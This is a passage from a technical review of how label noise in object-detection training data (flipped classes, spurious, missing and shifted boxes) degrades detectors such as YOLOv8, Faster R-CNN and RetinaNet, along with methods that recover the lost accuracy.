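The published pseudo-code for flips and jitter also lets the program draw the same box twice. Even if all boxes had equal chances, 15,000 draws from 30,000 training boxes would reach only about 39% of them. The counts in the thesis also suggest a shortfall. VOC's training portion has roughly 13,000 person boxes, so renaming half of them would send about 340 to each of the 19 other classes, but the lowest count in the thesis is 239. The thesis's "50%" for class flips is probably closer to 35 or 40%.

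Michielsen's jitter moves the centre of a box by up to 10% of the image's width and height, and changes the box's size by up to about 10%. A large object's jittered box still overlaps most of the original, and on VOC the corrupted boxes had a mean IoU of 0.55 with the originals. But a pedestrian 20 pixels wide in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide can end up with a box 100 pixels away, which amounts to a missing box plus a spurious one.

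Spurious boxes came in two sizes. The small ones covered 1.6% of the image on average and barely overlapped real objects. The large ones covered 28% and had a mean IoU of 0.25 with the real box they overlapped most.

The losses for class flips and small spurious boxes, in per cent of the clean AP50:95, were:

| Error type | YOLOv8, VOC | YOLOv8, VisDrone | YOLOv8, tumors | Faster R-CNN, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
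| Class flips at 50% | 12 | about 12 | 38 | 48 |
| Small spurious boxes | no clear loss | about 5 from 10% on | about 19 from 20% on | 18 at 10%, then erratic |

The remaining two types, missing boxes and jitter, were also milder on VOC than elsewhere. With missing boxes, YOLOv8's score fell from 0.541 to 0.519 at the 30% level, was 0.522 at 40% and fell to 0.462 at 50%, a total loss of 15 per cent. Jitter lowered the score by 10 per cent at the 40% level. On VisDrone, missing boxes lowered it by about 30 per cent and jitter by about 35 per cent, both at the 50% level.

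The gap between 12 and 48 per cent in the first row can't be put down to the difference between one-stage and two-stage detectors, because the two models were trained differently and there was only one run. Michielsen started YOLOv8 from weights trained on COCO, whose 80 classes include all 20 of VOC's, so it had already been trained on many correctly labelled examples of those classes. The thesis mentions no such pretraining for Faster R-CNN, which also trained for only 10 epochs against YOLOv8's 100.

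### How the error types rank

The table below puts the three studies on one scale, the loss in per cent of the clean score.

| Study and noise rate | Class flips | Jitter | Missing | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoo and colleagues, 20% | 6.4 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Chadwick and Newman, 25% | 20 | 8 | 6 | 11 (per image) |
| Chadwick and Newman, 50% | 39 | 20 | 18 | 7 (per image) |
| Michielsen, YOLOv8 on VOC, 50% | 12 | 10 (at 40%) | 15 | about 0 |

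Flipped class labels degrade detectors most on COCO and KITTI. On VOC, they hurt YOLOv8 more than missing boxes did below the 50% level, but less at 50%. Randomly placed spurious boxes degrade detectors least wherever the error rates are comparable.

Jitter's rank among the four error types is the least settled, because papers define its percentage differently. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, tested all four types on aerial photographs whose objects average 12.7 pixels across. Missing and spurious boxes lowered mAP by less than 2 points even at 60%, while 30% jitter cut it nearly in half. However, their 30% jitter shifts and resizes every box by a random amount of up to 30% of its size, whereas 30% class flips leave seven boxes in ten correct. They took this jitter procedure from an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues,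 which, according to *FMG-Det* (2025), showed that jitter does more damage than class noise. Both results are compatible with the ranking on COCO, because Ryoo and colleagues corrupt only a share of the boxes instead of moving all of them.

Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, tested label errors in instance segmentation, where the network also traces each object's outline. Flipping 20% of class names lowered mask AP by 1.3 points, from 30.1 with clean labels. Deleting 20% of the objects lowered it by the same amount, and flips confined to related classes lowered it by 1.2 points.

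### Why class flips cost most

Theory alone would not predict that class flips do the most harm, because evenly spread flips barely change the ideal ranking when there are 80 classes. The 2.4 points lost on COCO must therefore come mostly from limited data and the way networks train.

In the classification loss, a flipped label acts like a missing box plus a spurious one. Renaming a dog "cat" removes an example of a dog and adds a false example of a cat. If the two effects simply added up, flips would reduce accuracy by about as much as missing and spurious boxes combined. This holds approximately on COCO, where the drops from missing and spurious boxes sum to 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.2 points at the four noise levels, and flips cause drops of 0.9, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.4. The match may be partly luck, and it fails on KITTI at 50% noise, where the sum is 15 points and flips cause a drop of 24, though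 the KITTI flips were of the harsher kind and there were fewer spurious boxes.

A flipped box is also more likely than a deleted one to affect training. The first stage of Faster R-CNN seldom samples the regions around a deleted box, but the regions around a flipped box still count as object regions, and the second stage reserves part of its sample for those. Kimhi and colleagues also measured a mean classification loss of 5.94 on objects with a wrong class name and 1.07 on clean ones. A loss of 5.94 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 0.3% for the annotated class, so the network gave the wrong name almost no probability while training kept pushing it to predict it. Ryoo and colleagues similarly suggest that flips interfere with what the network learns from the correct boxes, while the other errors mostly do not.

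Chadwick and Newman's second experiment supports this account. They trained two networks side by side, each selecting the other's training examples by leaving out those with the highest loss, a method called co-teaching. With 25% of images mislabeled, this raised the AP for cars from 0.506 to 0.617, close to the clean 0.629. Co-teaching only discards annotations, so most of the damage must have come from fitting wrong labels, not from having too few correct ones. At 50%, it did worse than ordinary training (0.342 against 0.385), perhaps because the networks could no longer distinguish the wrong label from an equally common correct one. A version that assessed each object separately reached 0.456. Chadwick and Newman give no score for co-teaching on clean data, so some of these gains may be unrelated to label errors.

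Evenly spread flips also affect classes unequally, because they move boxes out of common classes and scatter them over all the others, so a rare class can receive more false boxes than it has real ones. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a one-stage detector's mAP went from 15.8 on clean data to 16.5, 14.9, 14.6 and 13.7 as flips rose from 10 to 40%, and Faster R-CNN's went from 17.0 to 15.9, 15.7, 15.3 and 14.1. The one-stage detector's AP for vehicles, a common class, barely changed (24.5 to 24.2), while its AP for swimming pools, a rare one, fell from 4.7 to 0.3 at 20% flips and to zero at 40%. Faster R-CNN's AP for pools held up much better, at 17.1 with 20% flips and 15.2 with 40%. Michielsen likewise found that "person", which had by far the most boxes flipped on VOC, suffered least. Because mAP weights every class equally, large losses in a few rare classes can account for much of its drop.

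How easily a program can find a type of error is probably related to how much that error harms training. A program usually finds errors by comparing the annotation with a model's prediction, so it tends to miss errors that the model has learned to imitate. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) injected errors into four datasets of weeds and crops. At 20% noise, its method recognized 85 to 90% of missing boxes and 82 to 87% of spurious ones, but only 74 to 81% of class flips and 67 to 72% of misplaced boxes. The last two types are also the ones that degrade detectors most on COCO.

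### Why random spurious boxes cost least

A randomly placed spurious box leaves the correct annotations intact. It usually lands on a patch of wall, road or sky, and the training set contains thousands of similar patches treated as background. To reproduce the box, the network would have to memorize that one patch, because no visible feature predicts where such boxes occur. TIDE supports this on COCO, where false alarms on background lowered the detector's AP50 by 4.0 points both with clean annotations and with 20% spurious boxes.

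In Michielsen's thesis, YOLOv8's performance hardly changed even when a typical VOC class had nearly as many spurious boxes as real ones. At the 50% level, each of the 20 classes received about 750 spurious boxes, while the classes other than "person" had around 900 real training boxes on average. Much of this tolerance depends on the random placement of the spurious boxes. By contrast, the company logos labeled "apple" in COCO look alike, and a network can learn them as easily as it learns fruit.

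Michielsen goes further and concludes that spurious boxes regularize YOLOv8, meaning that they keep it from memorizing its training images and so improve its results on new ones. The evidence is that AP50:95 on VOC stayed between 0.534 and 0.545 at every level of small spurious boxes, compared with about 0.54 for clean labels. A regularizer should raise the score, but here it stayed about the same.

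The differences are also within the experiment's noise. The thesis's seed formula gives the clean runs the same random seeds in every experiment, yet their average score was 0.54 in the experiment with small spurious boxes and 0.55 in the one with large ones. That gap of 0.01 between identically prepared runs is as wide as the whole range of scores with small spurious boxes. With large boxes, the score moved between 0.557 and 0.532, which if anything suggests a slight loss.

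AP did clearly fall at an IoU threshold of 0.95, which only near-perfect boxes pass, from 0.14 to 0.12 after the first 10% of small spurious boxes. Michielsen interprets the drop as a loss of placement accuracy that comes with regularization. It could at least as easily be plain damage, since the box loss trains the detector on the edges of every spurious box, and those edges correspond to nothing. Class flips at 10% lowered the same measure from 0.15 to 0.095 without moving any edges, so it evidently depends on more than box placement.

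Results on the other datasets also count against the claim. The thesis treats the stable scores on VisDrone and the tumor scans, after initial drops of 5 and 19 per cent, as further signs of regularization, but both scores stayed below their clean level. Networks memorize small datasets most readily, so a regularizer should help most there. Yet on the tumor set, which has fewer than 1,200 boxes, large spurious boxes had cut YOLOv8's clean score by a quarter by the 40% level. Faster R-CNN did not benefit on VOC or COCO either, and on COCO its score fell slightly with each increase in spurious boxes. On VOC, a small regularizing benefit could still be masked by a harm of about the same size. Testing for it would take more clean runs and a YOLOv8 that had not already learned VOC's 20 classes from COCO.

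## Experiments that delete boxes at random

Missing boxes are common in real datasets, so researchers have studied them on their own and at higher rates than in the mixed experiments. Wu and colleagues estimate that 17% of objects in COCO have no box, and 57% in Open Images, a collection of millions of photographs with 600 classes. Deleting a third or half of the boxes in an experiment is therefore not unrealistic.

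Wu and colleagues deleted 30%, 40% or 50% of the boxes in PASCAL VOC, evenly across its 20 classes, and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. On the VOC 2007 test images, AP50 was 81.28 with all boxes, 76.75 with 30% deleted, 74.62 with 40% and 69.11 with 50%. These are relative losses of 5.6%, 8.2% and 15.0%, and they conclude that detectors are fairly robust to missing boxes. Xu, Bai and Ghanem (2019), who also used VOC, hold in *Missing Labels in Object Detection* that annotation quality strongly affects performance. Wu and colleagues' results give some support to both views. Deleting the first 30% of boxes lowered AP50 by 4.5 points, but going from 40% to 50% lowered it by another 5.5.

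These scores mainly measure damage to the second stage, because the proposals came from a first stage that Wu and colleagues had trained beforehand. In a separate test, they trained the first stage with 30% of the boxes missing and the second stage with all the boxes, and accuracy did not change. That fits the sampling argument, in which the first stage rarely samples a region over an unboxed object.

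### Splitting the loss into two causes

Deleting a box removes a positive example and makes training treat the object's regions as background. Wu and colleagues separated these effects with a control in which they deleted the same boxes but excluded every proposal that matched a deleted box from training. The drop from the clean score to the control's score measures the effect of losing positive examples, and the drop from the control's score to the score under ordinary training measures the effect of treating objects as background.

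| Boxes deleted | Ordinary training | Control | Points lost to fewer examples | Points lost to objects trained as background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.75 | 79.26 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 74.62 | 77.50 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 69.11 | 74.54 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

Neither cause dominates. The control also gives a rough upper limit on how much a method can recover if it only stops training from using the wrong background labels. At 50% deletion, even a perfect method of this kind would leave the detector 6.7 points below its clean score, because the deleted positive examples would still be missing.

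The simplest such method trains only on background proposals that overlap some annotated box by at least 0.1 or 0.2. A region that partly covers an annotated dog seldom contains a second, unannotated object, so its background label is probably right. The method scored 74.68, 73.99 and 71.41 at deletion rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, which is worse than ordinary training at the first two rates and better at 50%. Wu and colleagues explain that it discards most of the true background. For example, if a bottle that looks like a pedestrian stands far from every box, the detector never learns that it is not a pedestrian.

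Their own method, Soft Sampling, keeps the distant regions and gives them less weight. A background proposal whose largest IoU with any box is $o$ gets the weight

$$G(o)=a+(1-a)\,e^{-b\,e^{-c\,o}}$$

with $a=0.25$, $b=50$ and $c=20$. The weight is 0.25 for a proposal that touches no box, 0.55 at an IoU of 0.2 and 0.91 at 0.3. AP50 rose to 78.24, 76.78 and 73.50. This recovers 1.5 of the 2.5 points lost to false background at 30% deletion, and 4.4 of the 5.4 points at 50%. A variant that lowers the weight of regions where an earlier detector gave high scores did slightly worse, and it requires training twice.

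### Lower scores and fixed thresholds

Average precision understates the damage. Wu and colleagues recomputed mAP at 30% deletion while counting only detections above a minimum score, and the gap between the two detectors widened as they raised the minimum. It widened because the detector scored unboxed objects lower than boxed ones, roughly as the $(1-r)p$ rule predicts. The detector still ranked the unboxed objects above true background, so it reached an mAP of 84% on the training images even though 30% of the objects there had no box.

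*Soft Sampling*'s headline result depends on a minimum score of zero, which no one uses in a product. A personal blog post, *sampling techniques for partially annotated detection* (2019), raised this objection and reads the published curves as showing a significant drop once the minimum exceeds 0.4. The objection is fair, since a car that brakes only for pedestrians scoring above 0.5 will miss more of them after training with missing boxes, even if the benchmark score has barely moved. But much of this loss should be recoverable by resetting the threshold, because the ranking of detections survives. Wu and colleagues advise setting the threshold separately for each class. This requires some images with every object boxed, since otherwise many correct detections would count as false alarms.

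In *Counting Canola*, Andvaag, Krys and colleagues (2024) measured how deleting training boxes affects a detector when its score threshold stays fixed. They trained YOLOv4 Tiny, a small one-stage detector, to find canola seedlings in drone photographs. They deleted boxes at random, with probabilities from 5% to 90%, trained five detectors at each level, and tested them on fields that had supplied no training images. They defined accuracy as correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, missed seedlings and false alarms, counting only detections that scored above 0.5. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of deleted boxes, and the seedling counts that farmers want soon became useless.

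Under the $(1-r)p$ rule, an ideal detector would have done even worse, reporting nothing once half the boxes were gone. The gradual decline suggests that real networks do not shrink all scores by the same factor. Andvaag and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, so they did not measure how much of the lost accuracy a lower threshold would restore.

### Complete images against incomplete ones

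Someone who can annotate only a fixed number of boxes has to choose between annotating a few images fully and many images partly. Yang and colleagues compared the two on VOC and COCO with Faster R-CNN. In one setting they deleted a share of the boxes and kept every image. In the other they discarded the same share of whole images and left the rest complete, so both settings had the same number of boxes. The smaller set of complete images gave the higher AP50.

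Wu and colleagues' control supports the same conclusion, but this test is stricter because discarding images also removes scenes and background that could have helped. Training on complete images works better despite that loss, so the measured advantage probably understates the harm of training the detector to treat unlabeled objects as background.

Yang and colleagues' third setting used the incomplete images with the positive-unlabeled risk, and its AP50 was between those of the other two settings. They applied the risk only in the first stage, but it still improved the final score. With half of the VOC boxes missing, it also raised the share of objects covered by the 500 best proposals. Missing boxes can therefore harm the first stage at that rate, although Wu and colleagues saw no effect at 30%. With no boxes deleted, the risk still added 0.2 points on VOC and 0.3 on COCO. Yang and colleagues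 suggest this is because the original annotations already lack some boxes, but gains that small could also be chance.

They also followed individual objects through training. They withheld 10% of the VOC boxes and checked whether the detector found those objects just before and just after it trained on the image containing them. Over the first five passes through the data, the detector found more of the unboxed objects, because it learned from other images what such objects look like. But it found fewer of them immediately after each time it trained on their own image. Training on other images raises these objects' scores and training on their own image lowers them, which would explain why they end up with middling scores rather than very low ones.

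Ma, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative analysis of the improvement provided by comprehensive annotation*, found a large advantage for complete annotation. They used DeepLesion, a public set of CT scans in which radiologists had marked only about half of the lesions during routine work. Three radiologists then marked every lesion at one time-point for most patients. A detector trained on the original 22,919 boxes found 56.1% of the lesions in a fully annotated test set, averaged over several false-alarm rates. A detector trained on the fully annotated images, with 24,254 boxes in fewer than half as many scans, found 66.0%. Treating unmarked lesions as background in training may not explain the whole 9.9-point difference. Radiologists choose which lesions to mark, so the original boxes may also over-represent certain kinds of lesion, while the test set contains every kind.

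Ma and colleagues then combined the two sets into one with 38,517 training boxes and kept a random 80, 60, 40 or 20% of them. With two false alarms allowed per image, the detector found 72.3% of the lesions with every box and 70.8% with four fifths of them. They fitted a power law to the share of lesions missed at four false alarms per image:

$$\text{missed}=8.93\,x^{-0.363}$$

where $x$ is the number of training boxes. Halving the boxes multiplies the missed share by $2^{0.363}$, or 1.29. By this formula the detector misses 19% of the lesions with all the boxes and 35% with a fifth of them. The starting point was itself incomplete, because the combined set includes many scans that still have only the routine marks. A deletion curve that began from complete annotations might fall more steeply at first.

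### Focal loss and the background recalibration loss

Zhang and colleagues ran the deletion experiment on RetinaNet, which trains on all its anchors. They combined the 2007 and 2012 editions of VOC and made three incomplete versions of the training set by removing one box from each image, half the boxes in each image, or all but one. Images with a single box kept it in every version. The middle column below gives the results with the ordinary focal loss, and the last column gives the results with the loss Zhang and colleagues designed to replace it.

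| Boxes deleted | AP50, focal loss | AP50, background recalibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| 20.6% | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| 39.0% | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| 65.0% | 59.8 | 66.2 |

RetinaNet with the focal loss lost 6.8, 12.2 and 22.1 per cent of its clean AP50, and 12.6, 16.8 and 27.7 per cent of its clean AP at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75. The larger relative drops at 0.75 suggest that missing boxes also make the predicted boxes less precise, probably because fewer examples contribute to the box loss.

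The focal loss magnifies the effect of missing boxes mostly by shrinking the weight of easy background, as in the earlier comparison of an unboxed dog with a patch of sky. The table shows how Zhang and colleagues counter this. It gives the gradient, which sets how hard training pushes a region's score up or down, for a region labeled background. The gradient is taken with respect to the network's raw output before it becomes a score, with $\gamma=2$ and no class weights. Positive numbers push the score down and negative ones push it up.

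| Object score the network gives | Plain logarithmic loss | Focal loss | Background recalibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (a patch of sky) | 0.010 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| 0.6 (a doubtful dog without a box) | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 (an obvious dog without a box) | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.003 |

The focal loss barely changes the gradient from an obvious dog whose box was deleted, but it nearly removes the gradient from the sky. RetinaNet also divides the summed loss by the number of anchors matched to boxes. Deleting boxes reduces that number, which increases the weight of every wrong background label that remains.

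Zhang and colleagues' background recalibration loss changes the rule for anchors whose IoU with every box is below 0.1. Let $p_t$ be the network's probability that the region is background. Apart from a constant weight, the loss is

$$BRL(p_t)=\begin{cases}-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t & \text{if } p_t>0.5\\[2pt] -p_t^{\gamma}\log(1-p_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the focal loss for background. The second is the focal loss for an object, so once the network assigns "dog" a probability above 50%, training proceeds as though the dog had a box. The loss is continuous at that point, but its gradient jumps from 0.30 to −0.30.

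This relies on the network being right. An anchor on real background that happens to score 0.9 also has its score pushed slightly upward, so training no longer corrects confident false alarms far from any box. Zhang and colleagues report that switching at a higher value of $p_t$, which would treat even less certain regions as objects, made the gradients unstable early in training and kept the network from converging. When the annotations are complete, their loss lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on VOC and, in a separate test, by 0.7 on COCO.

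The reversed gradient probably accounts for only a small part of the benefit. With 65% of the boxes deleted and the affected anchors at full weight, recalibration raised AP50 from 59.8 to 60.8. Also cutting those anchors' weight to a tenth raised it to 66.1. With their weight halved, AP50 was about 62 under the ordinary focal loss and 62.9 with the reversal. Most of the gain seems to come from giving distant background less weight, which is also the idea behind Soft Sampling. Ignoring the distant anchors gave about the same result as ordinary training, much as Wu and colleagues found at moderate rates.

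Zhang and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on the proposals with the highest loss instead of a random sample. Unboxed objects tend to have a high loss, so this method should select them. The detector lost only 3.5 and 7.8 per cent of its clean AP50 at the two lower deletion rates, less than RetinaNet, but with 65 per cent of boxes deleted it lost 23.3 per cent, slightly more than RetinaNet.

Their largest gain came on COCO with half of each class's boxes deleted, where AP50:95 was 23.7 with the focal loss and 32.7 with theirs. This 9-point gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Co-mining*, deleted half the boxes in each COCO image, and an ordinary RetinaNet still reached 30.4.

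### Giving the missing objects their labels back

Soft Sampling and the recalibration loss mostly limit the harm of false background, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is not enough. These methods do not address the missing positive examples, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate harm. Wang and colleagues try to recover those examples with pseudo-labels, which are boxes that a detector draws itself and then trains on.

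Their method passes each image through the same network twice, once unchanged and once blurred or with altered colors. From each pass it takes the detections above a score threshold, then removes duplicates and any that overlap an annotated box. It adds the remaining detections from each pass to the annotated boxes and uses the combined set as labels for the other pass. Because the two versions of the image yield different predictions, each pass can supply objects that the other missed.

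Wang and colleagues tested this on three versions of the COCO training set, with one box per image, half the boxes, or all but one box per image deleted. RetinaNet's AP50:95 was 33.4, 30.4 and 20.9 with ordinary training and 35.4, 31.8 and 23.0 with their method. COCO has about seven boxes per image, so the first set lacks roughly one box in seven and the last about six in seven. The method's gains of 1.4 to 2.1 points are small compared with the 12.5-point drop from the first set to the last under ordinary training. The method depends on a detector that the missing boxes have already made less accurate. Wu and colleagues had decided against pseudo-labels because a weak detector also adds false boxes.

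Knowledge about the classes can also help. *Sampling Techniques for Large-Scale Object Detection* (2018), written for Open Images, proposes ignoring the classification loss for parts inside the box of a whole object, so that the detector isn't trained to treat an unannotated wheel on an annotated car as background. Xu and colleagues combined boxes with cheaper labels that only name the classes in an image.

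Researchers now call the problem sparsely annotated object detection. According to *MonoSAOD* (2026), early work gave less weight to doubtful background, and more recent work uses pseudo-labels. *MonoSAOD* estimates the 3D positions of objects from a single camera. In this setting, a confident class score is weak evidence that the predicted depth is right, so the method accepts a pseudo-label only after comparing its features with typical examples of the class and checking how uncertain the depth is.

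The strongest claim comes from *S²Teacher* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports nearly the accuracy of full annotation on DOTA, a dataset of aerial images with rotated boxes, when only 10% of the objects have a box. The method adds pseudo-labels gradually, starting with the easy objects, and reduces the training loss on objects that still have no label. If the result carries over to other datasets, most of the accuracy lost to having fewer examples can be recovered as well. Aerial images may be a favorable case, though, because one scene can contain many similar objects, so a few boxes may teach the detector to find the rest.

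All of this assumes that every class has at least some boxes. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) points out that existing methods treat objects of classes outside the fixed list as background. Pseudo-labels cannot restore a class that has lost all its boxes, because the network never learns to propose boxes for it.

### Keeping one box in every image

Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues never delete the only box in an image, and Wang and colleagues' harshest setting also leaves one box per image. Zhang and colleagues explain that images without boxes can make the gradients unstable when training uses few images at a time. Keeping one box in each image also makes the deletion milder than the percentage suggests.

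Zhang and colleagues removed boxes from VOC but left at least one in every image. Keeping only one box per image left 35% of the boxes, so the average image has 2.85. Removing one box from every image that had several removed 20.6% of the boxes, or 0.59 per image, so 59% of the images have more than one box and 41% have exactly one. Those single-box images hold 14% of all the boxes. Their version with "half" the boxes removed lacks only 39%, partly because single-box images keep their box and partly because of rounding.

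Without the rule, deleting half the boxes at random would leave at least a fifth of VOC's images with no boxes, and training would treat those images as empty. The rule also keeps the boxes of isolated objects, whose deletion would mislabel the most regions. It should have less effect on COCO, where few images have only one object.

Keeping at least one box per image also makes the deletion less even. In the harshest setting, a cat alone on a sofa always keeps its box, while a room with ten chairs loses nine. Confidence scores then fall more for crowded objects than for isolated ones. Because AP ranks all detections of a class together, this could lower AP in a way that uniform deletion would not. Yang et al. and Andvaag et al. instead gave every box the same chance of deletion, which matches the theory better. Someone deleting boxes to sabotage a detector would also have no reason to spare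 the last one in an image.

### Deleting small objects first

Annotators do not skip objects at random. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared existing annotations with more complete ones and found that the missing objects were often small. Detectors trained on the original boxes generally scored lower when tested against the fuller annotations. Some experiments imitate this pattern. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (2025), which uses images from ordinary and thermal cameras, deletes narrow boxes with a higher probability than wide ones on one of its two datasets.

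Sanner, Grauhan and colleagues (2024) tested mild box deletion on brain bleeds in *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients*. They trained a three-dimensional RetinaNet on CT scans from a public dataset, and in one run deleted the boxes for 20% of bleeds smaller than 1 cm³ and 10% of those smaller than 10 cm³. They tested only this combination of deletion rates. They scored detections at IoU thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, adding the stricter one because at 0.1 a box drawn for one bleed can also count as a match for a smaller bleed beside it. The results below use 0.3.

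On 30 test scans from the same public dataset, AP hardly changed (72.8 before and 73.2 after), but the share of bleeds that the detector found fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. On 18 scans from the hospital in Mainz, AP fell by 12%, from 51.4 to 45.3, and the share of bleeds found fell from 65.3% to 57.1%. The Mainz scans contain more small bleeds, which had lost the most boxes, and also differ from the training data in other ways, such as skull fractures. With so few scans, a handful of bleeds could produce much of the difference. Still, most of the harm would not have been visible in tests on scans that resembled the training data.

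## Experiments that shift and resize boxes

Shifting or resizing a box, unlike deleting it, keeps the object in training, so the damage depends on how far the box's edges move. Papers measure that distance in different units, so readers need to convert the noise levels to a common unit before comparing curves.

### From a shift to an IoU

Suppose a copy of a box keeps its size but moves by a fraction $a$ of its width and a fraction $b$ of its height. The copy and the original share $o=(1-a)(1-b)$ of a box's area, which gives

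$$IoU=\frac{o}{2-o}$$

A 10% shift along one axis gives an IoU of 0.90/1.10 = 0.82. The same shift along both axes gives 0.81/1.19 = 0.68, and a 20% shift along both gives 0.47, as in the earlier example. A smaller box with the same centre lies entirely inside the original, so its IoU is the ratio of their areas. With 90% of the width and height, that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

For small errors, the IoU is roughly 1 minus the sum of the four edge errors, each as a fraction of the box's width or height. Shifting and resizing therefore reduce the IoU by about the same amount when they move the edges equally far.

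Papers rarely report edge errors or IoU, and their noise percentages can mean different things. Ryoo and colleagues' 20% is the share of boxes that moved. In *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), every box moves, and 20% is the largest shift relative to the object's size. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost 5% of its clean score under Ryoo and colleagues' 20% noise, but lost 20% under Liu and colleagues'.

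### Errors on every box

For each box, Liu and colleagues drew four random numbers uniformly between $-r$ and $r$. Two shifted the centre by those fractions of the box's width and height, and the other two stretched or shrank the sides. The table gives AP50 on VOC 2007. The IoU columns are calculated from the noise formula: the first is for a box that moves by the average distance, $r/2$, along both axes, and the second is for the worst possible draw.

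| Noise level $r$ | IoU, average shift | IoU, worst case | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 77.2 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 76.3 | 71.5 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.43 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.25 | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| 40% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 42.5 | 45.0 |

At 10% noise, even the worst box would count as correct under AP50, and the score barely changes. At 40%, the average box would not. Faster R-CNN still keeps more than half of the score it gets with clean training boxes, so many of its predictions must be more accurate than the boxes it learned from.

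On COCO the stricter measures fall much further:

| Detector and noise level | AP50 | AP75 | AP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, clean | 58.1 | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, 20% | 54.3 | 31.4 | 30.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, 40% | 28.9 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| RetinaNet, clean | 56.1 | 39.0 | 36.7 |
| RetinaNet, 20% | 53.1 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| RetinaNet, 40% | 33.6 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

Newer detectors did worse under the same noise. *Spatial Self-Distillation for Object Detection with Inaccurate Bounding Boxes* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that at 40% noise, Deformable DETR fell from 46.8 to 5.0 and Sparse R-CNN from 45.0 to 6.0. The paper does not examine why.

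Liu and colleagues also measured classification and localization separately on VOC. Classification accuracy stayed high as the noise grew, while localization precision dropped steeply. This makes sense, because a region that matches a displaced dog annotation usually still shows most of the dog, so the network learns what dogs look like but locates their edges less precisely.

### Why random errors do not average out completely

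In theory, the box loss could tolerate these errors if they are symmetric. An image contains no information about which way its annotation is off, so the network's best prediction is the middle of the distribution of annotated edges, which is the true edge when errors are symmetric.

Label assignment interferes with this averaging because it compares candidate regions with the displaced annotation. Suppose an object is 100 pixels wide, its annotations err by up to 40 pixels to either side, and a candidate region lies 30 pixels to the right of the object. In one dimension, the region reaches an IoU of 0.5 only with annotations within 33 pixels of it, so it matches those between 3 pixels too far left and 40 too far right. These are 18 pixels too far right on average, so the network learns to move the region 12 pixels to the left instead of 30. If the annotations err by at most 10 pixels, the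 learned shift is off by only 3 pixels. This selection effect grows faster than the noise, which would help explain why the losses in the tables accelerate.

Displaced annotations also make a detector's scores less reliable, because the region that frames the object best no longer gets the most consistent "object" labels. A detector usually keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping candidates, so it may discard the best-placed one.

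Liu and colleagues' correction method addresses both problems. It groups all the regions that match one annotation into a bag, on the assumption that some of them fit the object better than the annotation does. First, an extra loss raises the score of the best region in each bag. Then training replaces the annotated box with a weighted average of itself and that region. The region's weight is its score raised to the power 7.5, capped at 0.85, so a region with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.45 and one with a score of 0.5 gets almost none. A last step refines the candidate regions several times to provide better ones to choose from.

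At 40% noise on VOC, the extra loss alone raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 42.5 to 56.0, and the full method reached 63.8. Because the extra loss does not correct the noisy box targets, much of the damage on VOC probably came from poor scoring of regions. On COCO, the full method raised AP50 by 13.7 points, of which the extra loss contributed only 3.7, and raised AP50:95 only from 10.3 to 18.6.

Wu and colleagues point out that a class score is a poor guide to a box's position, because the highest-scoring region may frame an animal's face, a neighboring object of the same class or a whole group. They added a component that learns positions from the noisy boxes and another that predicts how well each candidate box overlaps its object. These raised AP50:95 on COCO at 40% noise to 27.6, and training a new Faster R-CNN on the corrected boxes raised it to 29.3. The final score recovers 19 of the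 27.6 points that ordinary training lost, without any clean boxes. Random errors evidently leave most of the information about the objects' true edges in the dataset.

### What AP50 hides

In *Narrowing the Gap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) moved each of the four edges of every COCO training box independently, with normally distributed errors. Their noise parameter $\gamma$ is the root mean square of the edge error as a fraction of the object's width or height. They trained Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts from points in the image instead of anchors. At $\gamma=0.05$, FCOS kept 96.3% of its clean AP50:95 and Faster R-CNN kept 95.5%. At $\gamma=0.1$, FCOS kept 87.0% and Faster R-CNN 88.8%. Wang and colleagues call this decline disastrous, though it is only about a tenth of the score.

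Their parameter can also be used to compare the two studies. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, an edge moves by the shift of the centre plus or minus half the change in size. The root mean square of that sum is $r\sqrt{5/12}$, or $0.65r$, so Liu and colleagues' 20% and 40% correspond to 0.13 and 0.26. The clean Faster R-CNN scores in the two studies are nearly equal (37.5 and 37.9), so the losses below, given as percentages of the clean score, are reasonably comparable.

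| Study and stated noise | $\gamma$ | Loss in AP50 | Loss in AP75 | Loss in AP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20% | 0.13 | 6.5 | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, 40% | 0.26 | 50.3 | 91.9 | 72.8 |

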